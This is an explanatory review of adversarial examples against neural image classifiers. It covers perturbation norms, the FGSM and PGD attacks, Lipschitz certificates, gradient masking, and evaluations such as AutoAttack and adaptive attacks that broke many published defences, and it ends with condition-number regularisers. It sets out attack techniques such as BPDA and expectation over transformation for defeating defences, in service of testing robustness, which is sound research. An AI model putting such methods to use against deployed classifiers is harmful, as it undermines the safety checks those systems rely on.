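# Defences against adversarial perturbation in neural networks: conditioning regularisers, normalisation layers and the evidence on their effect

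## How small input changes become large output changes

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model make a mistake. The standard example is an image classifier, a neural network that takes in the pixel values of a picture, computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Changing each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one, although random noise of the same size has almost no effect. Researchers have proposed many defences that alter how networks are trained or built. Most try to limit how much the network amplifies a small change between input and output.

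Attacks of this kind on learned classifiers predate deep learning. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the first to 2004, when other researchers got spam past linear filters by changing a few words while keeping the messages readable. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) extended the attack to non-linear classifiers, including neural networks, and tested it on handwritten digits and on malware hidden in PDF files. Also in 2013, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the weakness in deep image classifiers and gave the perturbed inputs their usual name, adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, about half the answers were still correct under noise so strong that a person could hardly read the figures, but none were correct under adversarial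 changes about one sixteenth that size. Some of the perturbed inputs also fooled networks trained on entirely different images, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

### The size of a change and the attacker's budget

The input to the network is a list of n numbers, x, and the change is another list of n numbers, δ, so the network receives x + δ. The l2 norm of the change, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), is its straight-line length. The l∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the size of the largest change to any single number. The two can differ greatly, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without knowing which norm was used. On a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an l∞ norm of 0.1 and an l2 norm of 2.8, while changing only one pixel by 0.1 gives 0.1 for both.

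The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. The threat model consists of this budget, the norm used to measure the change, and an assumption about what the attacker knows. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the attacker's options as the set of valid inputs whose distance from the original is at most ε. Biggio and Roli distinguish three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its trained weights. A grey-box attacker knows roughly what kind of model it is and trains a substitute to practise on. A black-box attacker can do little more than send queries and read the answers. The white-box case is the worst case, and a defence that holds only while its workings stay secret has not reduced the network's sensitivity.

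Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly at every point within the budget. Nobody can test every point, so an attack searches for one that the model misclassifies. If it finds none, the input may be robust or the attack may have missed an error, so attacks give only an upper estimate of robust accuracy. Certified robust accuracy, the share of inputs for which someone can prove correct classification throughout the budget, is a lower bound. If an attack breaks 40 inputs in 100 and a proof covers 35 of the rest, robust accuracy lies between 35 and 60 per cent. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that being robust and being provably robust are independent properties. A network may be hard to fool even though there is no means of proving it. A linear classifier allows an exact proof for every input, and the proof may show that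 the classifier is fragile.

### How an attacker finds the change

Training a network adjusts its weights, θ, to lower a loss J(θ, x, y), which measures how badly the network's scores for input x fit the correct label y. An attacker can use the same method to raise the loss by adjusting the input while holding the weights fixed.

The simplest version comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Close to x the loss behaves roughly like a straight line: J rises by about g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ, where g is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each pixel. Under an l∞ budget each pixel can move by up to ε whatever the others do. The best choice is then to push every pixel by the full ε, up where its slope is positive and down where it is negative:

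x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It needs one gradient computation and raises the linear estimate of the loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). That sum explains much of why small perturbations can have surprisingly large effects. For a linear score with n weights of average magnitude m, the score changes by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical total grows only with √n. On a 784-pixel digit image with weights of similar size, the FGSM perturbation changes the score about 28 times as much as an equally visible random one.

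Goodfellow and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A network with an ordinary test error of about 1 per cent misclassified 89.4 per cent of the images after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. The same kind of network, trained on digits with each pixel randomly raised or lowered by ε, still misclassified 86.2 per cent of the FGSM images.

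The claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear has held up less well than FGSM, the attack method introduced with it. Many networks are piecewise linear, made of linear regions that meet at boundaries. If the claim were right, an image and its FGSM counterpart should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the FGSM direction crosses more boundaries than a random direction does. This does not refute the argument that many small contributions add up. But a single straight-line step is a poor way to find the worst point within the perturbation budget, so testing a network with only one step tends to make it look more robust than it is.

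Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and looks at the gradient afresh before each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard for l∞ budgets, one step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The attack starts at the original image or at a random point within the budget. It computes the gradient at the current point xᵗ and moves each pixel by a step size α. If the result lies outside the budget, the projection Π returns it to the nearest allowed point. For an l∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. For an l2 budget, the attack steps along the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the total change to length ε if it is longer. After a set number of steps, the attacker may restart from another random point, and the input counts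 as broken if any run succeeds. FGSM is the special case of one step of size ε from the original image. The algorithm of Biggio and colleagues already included the projection.

Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD finds the worst point by restarting it 100,000 times on individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they allowed that isolated worse points might exist. The conjecture assumes that the gradients are useful for finding adversarial inputs. A defence can make the gradients useless without removing those inputs, which researchers call gradient masking. For this reason, Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack, a fixed set of four complementary attacks, as the minimum test for any new defence.

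The best-known defence, adversarial training, uses the same attack to perturb inputs during training so that the network learns to label them correctly.

### How one layer stretches a change

A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a constant vector, and applies a simple function to each entry, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the input changes by δ, the product changes by Wδ, and the constant vector does not affect this change. How much one layer can enlarge a change therefore depends on how long Wδ can be compared with δ.

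Every matrix W maps some mutually perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, … to mutually perpendicular output directions u₁, u₂, …, scaling each by its own factor, so that W vᵢ = σᵢ uᵢ. The factors σᵢ are the singular values. The largest, σ₁, is the spectral norm, and the matrix can lengthen an input change by a factor of at most σ₁. The condition number κ is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. It equals 1 when the matrix scales all directions equally, and it grows without limit as the smallest singular value approaches zero while the largest stays fixed.

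Singh, Sinha and Krishnamurthy (2018), in *Neural Networks in Adversarial Setting and Ill-Conditioned Weight Space*, proposed that a high condition number is one cause of adversarial vulnerability. Their reasoning concerns relative change. For a square, invertible W, the disturbance grows by at most σ₁ and the signal x grows by at least the smallest singular value, so that

‖Wδ‖₂ / ‖Wx‖₂ ≤ κ · ‖δ‖₂ / ‖x‖₂

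The inequality is correct, but it becomes an equality only when the signal lies in the weakest direction and the disturbance in the strongest. Whether that happens depends on the data.

A classifier with two inputs illustrates this. It applies the matrix W = diag(10, 0.1), which multiplies the first input by 10 and the second by 0.1 and has a condition number of 100. The score is the sum of the two outputs, 10x₁ + 0.1x₂, and its sign determines the class, so the decision boundary is the line where the score is zero. The l2 distance from a point to the boundary is the absolute score divided by the length of the vector (10, 0.1), which is almost exactly 10.

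The input (0, 1) has a score of 0.1 and lies about 0.01 from the boundary. If an attacker lowers the first coordinate by 0.01, the factor of 10 turns this into a drop of 0.1, which reduces the score to zero. The input (1, 0) has a score of 10 and lies about 1.0 from the boundary. With the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, both points lie 1/√2, or about 0.71, from the boundary.

| W | Spectral norm | κ | Distance for (0, 1) | Distance for (1, 0) |
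|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(10, 0.1) | 10 | 100 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| diag(0.1, 0.001) | 0.1 | 100 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Identity | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 × identity | 10 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Uneven stretching greatly reduces robustness when the signal lies in a weak direction. It slightly increases robustness when the signal lies in the strong direction, so a penalty that pushed κ down to 1 would move the point (1, 0) closer to the boundary. κ alone therefore does not determine robustness. Neither does the spectral norm alone, as the rows that differ only in overall scale show, because scaling W changes the score and the attacker's effect on it by the same factor. A low κ can still be useful when the signal's direction is unknown, since it raises the worst case from 0.01 to 0.71, though it gives up the best case of 1.0. But training fits W to the data, so a high κ in a trained layer may mean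 only that the layer suppresses directions that carry no signal.

### From single layers to a guarantee for the network

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that the output never moves more than L times as far as the input. For multiplication by a matrix W, it is the spectral norm of W. The ReLU has a constant of 1, since replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch of an image, also has a constant of 1.

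Constants multiply when functions follow one another. If a change of length ‖δ‖₂ leaves layer one with length at most L₁‖δ‖₂, layer two receives that as its input and passes on at most L₂L₁‖δ‖₂, and so on to the end. For a network of K layers this gives

L ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K

Szegedy and colleagues derived this bound and calculated it for AlexNet, an image classifier. Its eight weight layers had bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. None is above 11, but their product is about 793,000.

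That figure is an upper bound, and the true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller, because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the direction that the next one stretches most. For example, if diag(10, 0.1) feeds into diag(0.1, 10), each matrix has a spectral norm of 10, so the bound is 100, but their product is the identity matrix, whose constant is 1. Each matrix also has a condition number of 100, while their product has a condition number of 1. Szegedy and colleagues rightly concluded that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large bound does not show that they exist.

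How small is small enough depends on the margin M, the score of the predicted class minus the next highest score. Let a be the score of the predicted class and b that of any rival, so that a − b is at least M. If the input moves by δ, the scores move by amounts Δa and Δb, and since the whole vector of scores moves by at most L‖δ‖₂,

(Δa)² + (Δb)² ≤ (L‖δ‖₂)²

The lead a − b shrinks fastest when a falls and b rises by equal amounts. Each can then be at most L‖δ‖₂/√2, and the lead shrinks by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂. No rival can catch up, and the answer cannot change, as long as

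‖δ‖₂ < M / (√2 · L)

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the result in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The right-hand side is a certified radius within which no attack can change the prediction, whatever the attacker knows. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) gives this bound alongside a version for l∞ budgets, M / (2L), where L is measured in the l∞ norm. The 2 appears because the two scores can each move by as much as L‖δ‖∞ in opposite directions. Both certificates guarantee only that the prediction stays the same, so a network that misclassifies an image may also provably misclassify every image within the radius.

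The radius depends only on the ratio of the margin M to the Lipschitz constant L. Multiplying the scores by 100 multiplies both by 100 and leaves the radius unchanged. Brau and colleagues give an example from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. An ordinary ResNet-56 network classified one image with a margin of 10.2, but a change to the image of size about 0.07 was enough to reduce that margin to zero. For the same image, a network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

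For ordinary networks, the certificate is too pessimistic to be very useful. On a small image classifier with no special training, Tsuzuku and colleagues computed an upper bound on L about 40 times larger than the steepest slope they could find. The median certified radius was 0.012, while DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, needed a median change of 0.97, roughly 80 times as much. The true safe distance lies between those figures, but neither method can locate it more precisely.

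Stretching factors are informative about attacks when they are measured for the whole network at a single input. Near a given image, the network acts roughly like a single matrix, and its output changes fastest along that matrix's leading singular direction. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports that perturbing an image along this direction worked better than perturbing it along most others, although the stretching fell off quickly outside a small neighbourhood of the image.

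### Where a defence can act

Some defences act on the weights of one layer at a time, by penalising a high condition number or by keeping the spectral norm near 1. They add little computation, and bounding every layer's norm also lowers the product bound. However, they do not account for how the layers combine or which directions carry the signal.

Other defences act on the whole map from input to output, either by penalising the gradient of the loss with respect to the input or by training on attacked inputs. These methods account for the combined effect of the layers, but only around the training images. Tsuzuku and colleagues also point out that a small gradient at the image itself can give a false sense of security, since the slope may be much steeper a short distance away.

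Normalisation layers keep the values inside a network in a convenient range. Designers usually add them for reasons unrelated to attacks, but they also scale any change in their input. Batch normalisation rescales each feature using statistics from a batch of training examples. At test time it uses stored values instead, multiplying the feature by γ/√(v + c), where γ is a learned factor, v the stored variance and c a small constant. The largest of these multipliers is the layer's Lipschitz constant, and it must be included when multiplying the constants of all the layers. Batch normalisation can also undo a defence that penalises weights. If the penalty halves the weights of the preceding layer, the standard deviation of the features halves too, so the normaliser's multiplier doubles and, apart from the effect of c, the combined gain of the two layers is unchanged. Tsuzuku and colleagues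 give this cancellation as one reason why methods that penalised only the weights could not certify radii as large as their own method, which accounts for the normaliser.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of an example's features and divides by their standard deviation, so its gain varies between inputs. Brau and colleagues note that the gain grows without limit as the variance of the features approaches zero. In practice, a small constant in the denominator keeps the gain finite, but the worst-case bound can still be very large. Szegedy and colleagues encountered the same problem in 2013 with an older kind of normaliser, whose bound depended entirely on the size of the constant its designer chose.

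## How defences are tested and how tests go wrong

Most defences come without a proof of robustness, so their published robust accuracy is only an upper estimate obtained from attacks. Anyone can verify a successful attack by feeding the changed image to the network. A failed attack is much weaker evidence of robustness, because a typical PGD run tries perhaps a hundred points in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images.

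Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that attacks very often fail because of a correctable error in how they were applied, such as too few steps or a badly chosen step size. They recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the result stays the same. On CIFAR-10 with an l∞ budget of 8/255, which lets each colour value move by 8 of its 255 levels, white-box attacks generally settle within 100 to 1,000 steps, but they cite a case that needed a million. Random trials cannot replace a directed search, because if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the failure.

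Running several attacks helps if the tester counts an image as robust only when it withstands all of them. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 30 of a hundred and another breaks images 21 to 50. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70 per cent, but only 50 images withstand both, so 50 per cent is the better estimate.

The designers of a defence usually run these attacks themselves, and they have little reason to keep going once the standard attacks fail. Carlini and colleagues ask designers to then try as hard as they can to break their own defence, and count only about one paper that re-tests existing defences for every ten that propose new ones.

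### Gradients that lead nowhere

Gradient masking, in which adversarial inputs exist but the gradients do not lead to them, is a common reason for an attack to fail. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause this and presents a countermeasure developed for each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because some operation has no useful slope or because rounding errors corrupt the calculation. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change in brightness usually alters no digit, so the slope is zero except at the thresholds, where a digit flips abruptly. Athalye and colleagues ran the network forward unchanged but computed the gradient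 as if each jump were a smooth ramp, a technique they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but following it for many steps still produces adversarial inputs. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80 per cent on CIFAR-10, which BPDA reduced to 30 per cent.

Stochastic gradients arise when the defence makes random choices at test time. One such defence resized each image by a random amount and padded it at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one draw is a poor guide to the next, so the attack fits a particular draw. Expectation over transformation (EOT) counters this by averaging the gradient over many draws at every step. An attack using EOT reduced the defence's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 32.8 per cent to zero, although the designers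 had dismissed an attack on a wide range of draws as computationally impossible.

When a defence runs a long loop before classifying an image, the gradient through the loop is a product of many factors, so it tends to vanish or explode. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model in such a loop to move the image towards a more probable one. An attacker can sometimes avoid the loop by searching only among images that it would leave unchanged. Against PixelDefend, Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9 per cent, from the 46 per cent its designers had reported.

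These cases come from a survey of nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main conferences. All nine were said to withstand a white-box attacker, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially, with an attack that succeeded on 45 per cent of digit images. The original claims held for the other two defences, which were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of it.

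The thermometer result also shows that a defence can undo some of the benefit of adversarial training. The remaining accuracy of 30 per cent was well below the 47 per cent that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The designers had trained their network on perturbations from an attack that coped poorly with the encoding, so it had learned to resist only a weak attack. A new penalty or layer tested only in combination with adversarial training may therefore be doing harm, and researchers need to compare the combination with adversarial training alone to rule that out.

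### How large scores hide the gradient

Gradient masking does not require an exotic component. The ordinary training loss can cause it when a network's scores are large. Let z₁, z₂, … be the scores for the classes, also called logits, and let y be the correct class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …), and the cross-entropy loss is J = −log p_y. Its gradient with respect to the input is

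∇ₓJ = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ

If the network is nearly certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term in the gradient is also close to 0.

Multiplying every class score by the same positive constant keeps the ranking of the classes the same for every input, and so keeps the true robust accuracy the same, but it makes the probabilities more extreme. With two classes and a lead of 2 for the correct one, the probability of the wrong class, 1 − p_y, is about 0.12. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises the lead to 20 and reduces this probability to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Multiplying by 10 again reduces it to about 10⁻⁸⁷, and the gradient of the loss shrinks with it. PGD with an l∞ budget uses only the sign of each gradient component, so in exact arithmetic the attack would be unaffected. But the 32-bit numbers in common use cannot represent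 positive values much below 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore rounds the gradient to zero, its sign is also zero, and the attack stays where it started.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. They ran 100 steps of PGD with ε = 0.031, first on the original network and then after dividing its scores by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original network, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the scores made the estimate of robustness far more accurate without changing any of the network's decisions. In a fuller test, an improved version of PGD that still used the cross-entropy loss left 79.67 per cent of images correctly classified, barely below the 81.30 per cent without any attack. The combined attacks of AutoAttack left 40.22 per cent, so the PGD result overstated the network's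 robustness by much more than the 43.17 per cent that Atzmon and colleagues had reported.

To avoid this failure, Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, loss:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The loss is the negative of a ratio. The numerator is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and the denominator is the highest score minus the third-highest. With scores of 5, 3 and 1 and the first class correct, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −200/400, which is also −0.5. The constant cancels, so the gradient with respect to the input is also the same at any scale. The loss is positive only when the network misclassifies the input, so raising it moves the input towards misclassification.

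An older loss uses only the numerator. It avoids the softmax, but it still scales with the scores. When Croce and Hein compared the two losses across 43 networks, robust accuracy was up to 21 points higher under the older loss and never more than 5 points lower. Higher robust accuracy here means a weaker attack.

### AutoAttack and its test of published defences

The four attacks in AutoAttack have fixed settings, so a tester has nothing to tune. Two of them are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. It starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best value has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. One version raises the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a form of the DLR loss that targets one wrong class at a time, and it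 tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

FAB, the third attack, searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 random changes to the image and checks the resulting scores, without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 networks show why they wanted a mixture of attacks. The figures are the percentages of images still classified correctly under attack, with an l∞ budget of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

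| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
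| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient-based attacks agree to within half a percentage point and the gradient-free attack is weaker, as expected when gradients are informative. The attacks disagree widely in the other rows. The max-Mahalanobis network, which replaces the usual training loss, looks almost invulnerable to the cross-entropy attack but has no robustness against the DLR attack. On the k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, FAB finds no adversarial examples, while Square Attack, usually the weakest of the four on CIFAR-10, is the most effective.

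The full study covered more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of which had appeared at leading conferences. Of the 49 models without random components, 48 scored below their published figures, 13 of them by more than 10 points and eight by more than 30. The largest drop, from 64.25 per cent to zero, was for a network trained on handwritten digits. The exception scored 0.03 points above its published figure, which its designers had obtained with 180 restarts of PGD, a test that requires far more computation. Croce and Hein evaluated randomised defences separately, averaging over the randomness. All nine results were below the published ones, seven by more than 10 points.

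The drops varied widely. Many adversarially trained networks lost only 2 to 5 points, which suggests their designers had tested them reasonably well. A published robust accuracy from this period may therefore be nearly right or entirely wrong, and a reader cannot tell which from the number alone.

### Attacks built for one defence

An adaptive attack is one designed after the defence is complete, by an attacker who knows fully how the defence works and is restricted only by the threat model. Almost no defence papers included such an attack in 2017, but by 2020 nearly all did. To find out whether defences had become more robust as a result, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen from recent leading conferences, each chosen to illustrate a different idea. Using only existing techniques, they showed that every one was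 substantially less robust than reported. They thought the original tests had failed because of poor method, often because the designers had borrowed an "adaptive" attack built against a different defence.

The k-winners-take-all network was one of the thirteen defences. Tiny changes to the input alter which outputs are among the largest, so the scores jump abruptly from one level to another. The designers intended these jumps to make gradients useless. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, which smoothed out the jumps and revealed the overall slope. Their attack reduced the accuracy of the version with adversarial training from 50.0 to 0.16 per cent, so this defence, like thermometer encoding, had made adversarial training less effective.

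Another defence combined several networks through an error-correcting code, so that a few wrong outputs should not change the final answer. Its implementation passed the outputs through a chain of exponentials and logarithms, and the rounding errors corrupted the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary operations, targeted each wrong class in turn and restarted the attack five times. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 57 per cent to under 5 per cent.

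Some defences also reject suspicious inputs, so a successful attack must both cause an error and avoid detection. One detector added noise to each image and checked whether the scores shifted more than they would for a normal image. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4 per cent of attacks. It could detect images made with PGD, which tends to make the network abnormally confident, and images from attacks that minimise the change, which lie so close to the decision boundary that noise easily changes the classification. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a clean image from another class and looked for a perturbation that would give the attacked image the same scores as the clean one. Once they also averaged over the noise, every attack fooled the classifier and the detector caught none.

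Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. AutoAttack was built in the hope that a fixed procedure could handle most of the evaluation. Both studies tested some of the same defences, so their results can be roughly compared. Against the max-Mahalanobis loss, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to zero, while the purpose-built attack reduced it to just under 0.5 per cent. Against k-winners-take-all, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 18.50 per cent and the adaptive attack to 0.16 per cent, although on a different network. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack more queries and restarts, it reduced their own network's accuracy to 8.0 per cent on a sample of 500 images. AutoAttack therefore showed that both defences were weak, but it badly overestimated the remaining robustness of k-winners-take-all. This fits Croce and Hein's advice to use it only as a minimum test.

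A later case shows that the error can be large enough to hide a failure. "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", a defence from 2024, feeds the network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several of its layers and merges them with a rule called CrossMax. Its designers tested it with AutoAttack and reported robustness close to the best known, without the extra computation of adversarial training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained it from the official code and confirmed the AutoAttack results at a perturbation budget of 8/255, with accuracy of about 62 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

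They then strengthened the attack in stages. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD with 500 steps reduced accuracy to 54.0 per cent. They then replaced CrossMax with a simple average, attacked that easier network and tested the resulting images on the real one, which lowered accuracy to 32.6 per cent. Averaging the gradient over the defence's randomness lowered it to 27.5 per cent, and more steps, more averaging and a different loss lowered it to 11.3 per cent. Combining this attack with one from a second team gave accuracies of about 11 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 14 per cent on CIFAR-100. They tested only 100 images from each dataset, so the final figures could be off by several points, but sampling error cannot explain a fall of 50 points.

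### Warning signs

A reader who cannot re-run an attack can still look for results that would be impossible if the attack were working properly. Athalye et al. and Carlini et al. list several such results, and four are easy to check for in published tables and graphs.

Accuracy under attack should never rise as the perturbation budget grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. Accuracy that levels off well above zero as the budget grows is suspicious for a similar reason.

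An iterative attack such as PGD should do at least as much damage as a single-step attack such as FGSM, because many small steps can reach any point that one large step can. If FGSM does more damage, PGD has probably become stuck.

A black-box attack should not beat a white-box attack, since a white-box attacker can ignore the extra information about the network. Thermometer encoding failed this check in its designers' results. Adversarial images made for a different network reduced its accuracy to 67 per cent, while the white-box attack left it at 80 per cent. The same reasoning applies when random search or a gradient-free attack finds errors that a gradient-based attack misses.

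An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker with an l∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The error-correcting defence had a reported accuracy of nearly 40 per cent at that budget on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10 per cent. Its designers took the decline in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy so far above guessing at a budget of 0.5 was evidence of masking.

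A regulariser that changes only how a network trains can mask gradients by accident and produce these signs. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, studied networks whose training protects the privacy of the data by capping each example's gradient and then adding noise. Earlier researchers had found that some of these networks resisted PGD unusually well. Boenisch and colleagues trained several on handwritten digits. When the cap and the noise were both high, PGD's success rate levelled off below 100 per cent after about ten steps. They then tried an attack that uses only the predicted class, not gradients. With an l2 budget of 1, it succeeded on 98.3 per cent of images for one of these private networks, against 19.1 per cent for an ordinary network of the same design. PGD had missed this weakness because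 the private network's gradients were masked. A second design trained in the same way did not show the plateau, so the masking also depended on the architecture.

A defence can show no warning signs and still not be robust. Carlini and colleagues describe their own checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, and expect that some useless defences would pass it. Other reassuring signs can also mislead. When an attack on "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" targeted a class such as "cat", the changes it made looked recognisably cat-like, as researchers had previously seen with robust networks. The designers took this as support for their claim of robustness, but the defence's accuracy under attack still fell to 11 per cent.

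A more direct check is to try the attack on a problem with a known answer. Zhang and colleagues retrained the last layer of the network so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should find all of them. The attack from the original evaluation of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" succeeded in only 60 per cent of cases, so running this test before publication would have exposed the problem.

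Faulty attacks can also make a defence look weaker than it is. In the first version of their report, Zhang and some of his colleagues ran several attacks in sequence and measured each attack's budget from the previous attack's output, so the total change could reach ten times the permitted size. One of the defence's designers found the error, and the figures of 11 and 14 per cent come from the corrected version. For the new PGD attack, the team saved the perturbed images to disk and wrote a separate program that only evaluated them against the original images and the original defence.

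## Penalising layers with a high condition number

Sinha, Singh and Krishnamurthy (2018), researchers at Adobe, proposed that high condition numbers make networks easier to attack. To test this, they added a penalty to the training loss that lowers the condition numbers. In most of their tests, which used small image classifiers, the penalty raised accuracy under attack. They published the work in a workshop volume as *Neural Networks in an Adversarial Setting and Ill-Conditioned Weight Space*.

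### From relative error to a training penalty

The argument comes from numerical analysis, where the condition number κ(A) measures how much an error in b can change the solution x of the linear system Ax = b. For a small change in b, the relative change in x is at most κ(A) times the relative change in b. A layer computes in the opposite direction, from x to the output. Singh and colleagues subtract the layer's constant vector, which leaves Wx, and apply the same result to the inverse of W, which has the same condition number as W.

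This gives their bound on relative change:

‖Wδ‖₂ / ‖Wx‖₂ ≤ κ(W) · ‖δ‖₂ / ‖x‖₂

If κ is 17.56, a 1 per cent change in the input can change Wx by at most 17.56 per cent. If training brings κ down to 3.73, the limit falls to 3.73 per cent.

To lower κ, Singh and colleagues push WᵀW towards the identity matrix I. Each entry of WᵀW is the dot product of two columns of W, so WᵀW equals I when the columns all have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular. Every singular value is then 1, and so is κ. The paper gives the penalty as λ(WᵀW − I), which is a matrix and not a number, and does not name a norm. The usual form, which Bansal, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?*, took as their baseline, squares all the entries and adds them up. For a matrix with at least as many rows as columns, this equals a sum over the singular values:

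λ ‖WᵀW − I‖²_F = λ Σᵢ (σᵢ² − 1)²

Its gradient is 4λW(WᵀW − I), which takes only matrix multiplications, so training never has to compute a singular value.

The penalty is only a proxy for κ. The matrix diag(10, 0.1) has κ = 100 and, with λ = 1, a penalty of about 9,802, nearly all of it from the larger singular value. Ten times the 2 × 2 identity has the ideal κ of 1 but a penalty of 19,602. Because the penalty pulls every singular value towards 1, it changes a layer's overall gain as well as how evenly the layer stretches its inputs, and an improvement in robustness could come from either. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a later version of the penalty that replaces the fixed target of 1 with the layer's own average squared singular value, which evens out the stretching at any scale.

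Singh and colleagues also state that W in the penalty is "l2-normalized", but don't say how they normalised it. If they scaled each column to length 1, diag(10, 0.1) would become the identity and incur no penalty, even though the layer's κ would still be 100. If they divided the whole matrix by one number, the penalty would still favour equal singular values. The condition numbers they measured fell, so the version they used worked at least partly as intended.

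### Convolution filters and the choice of λ

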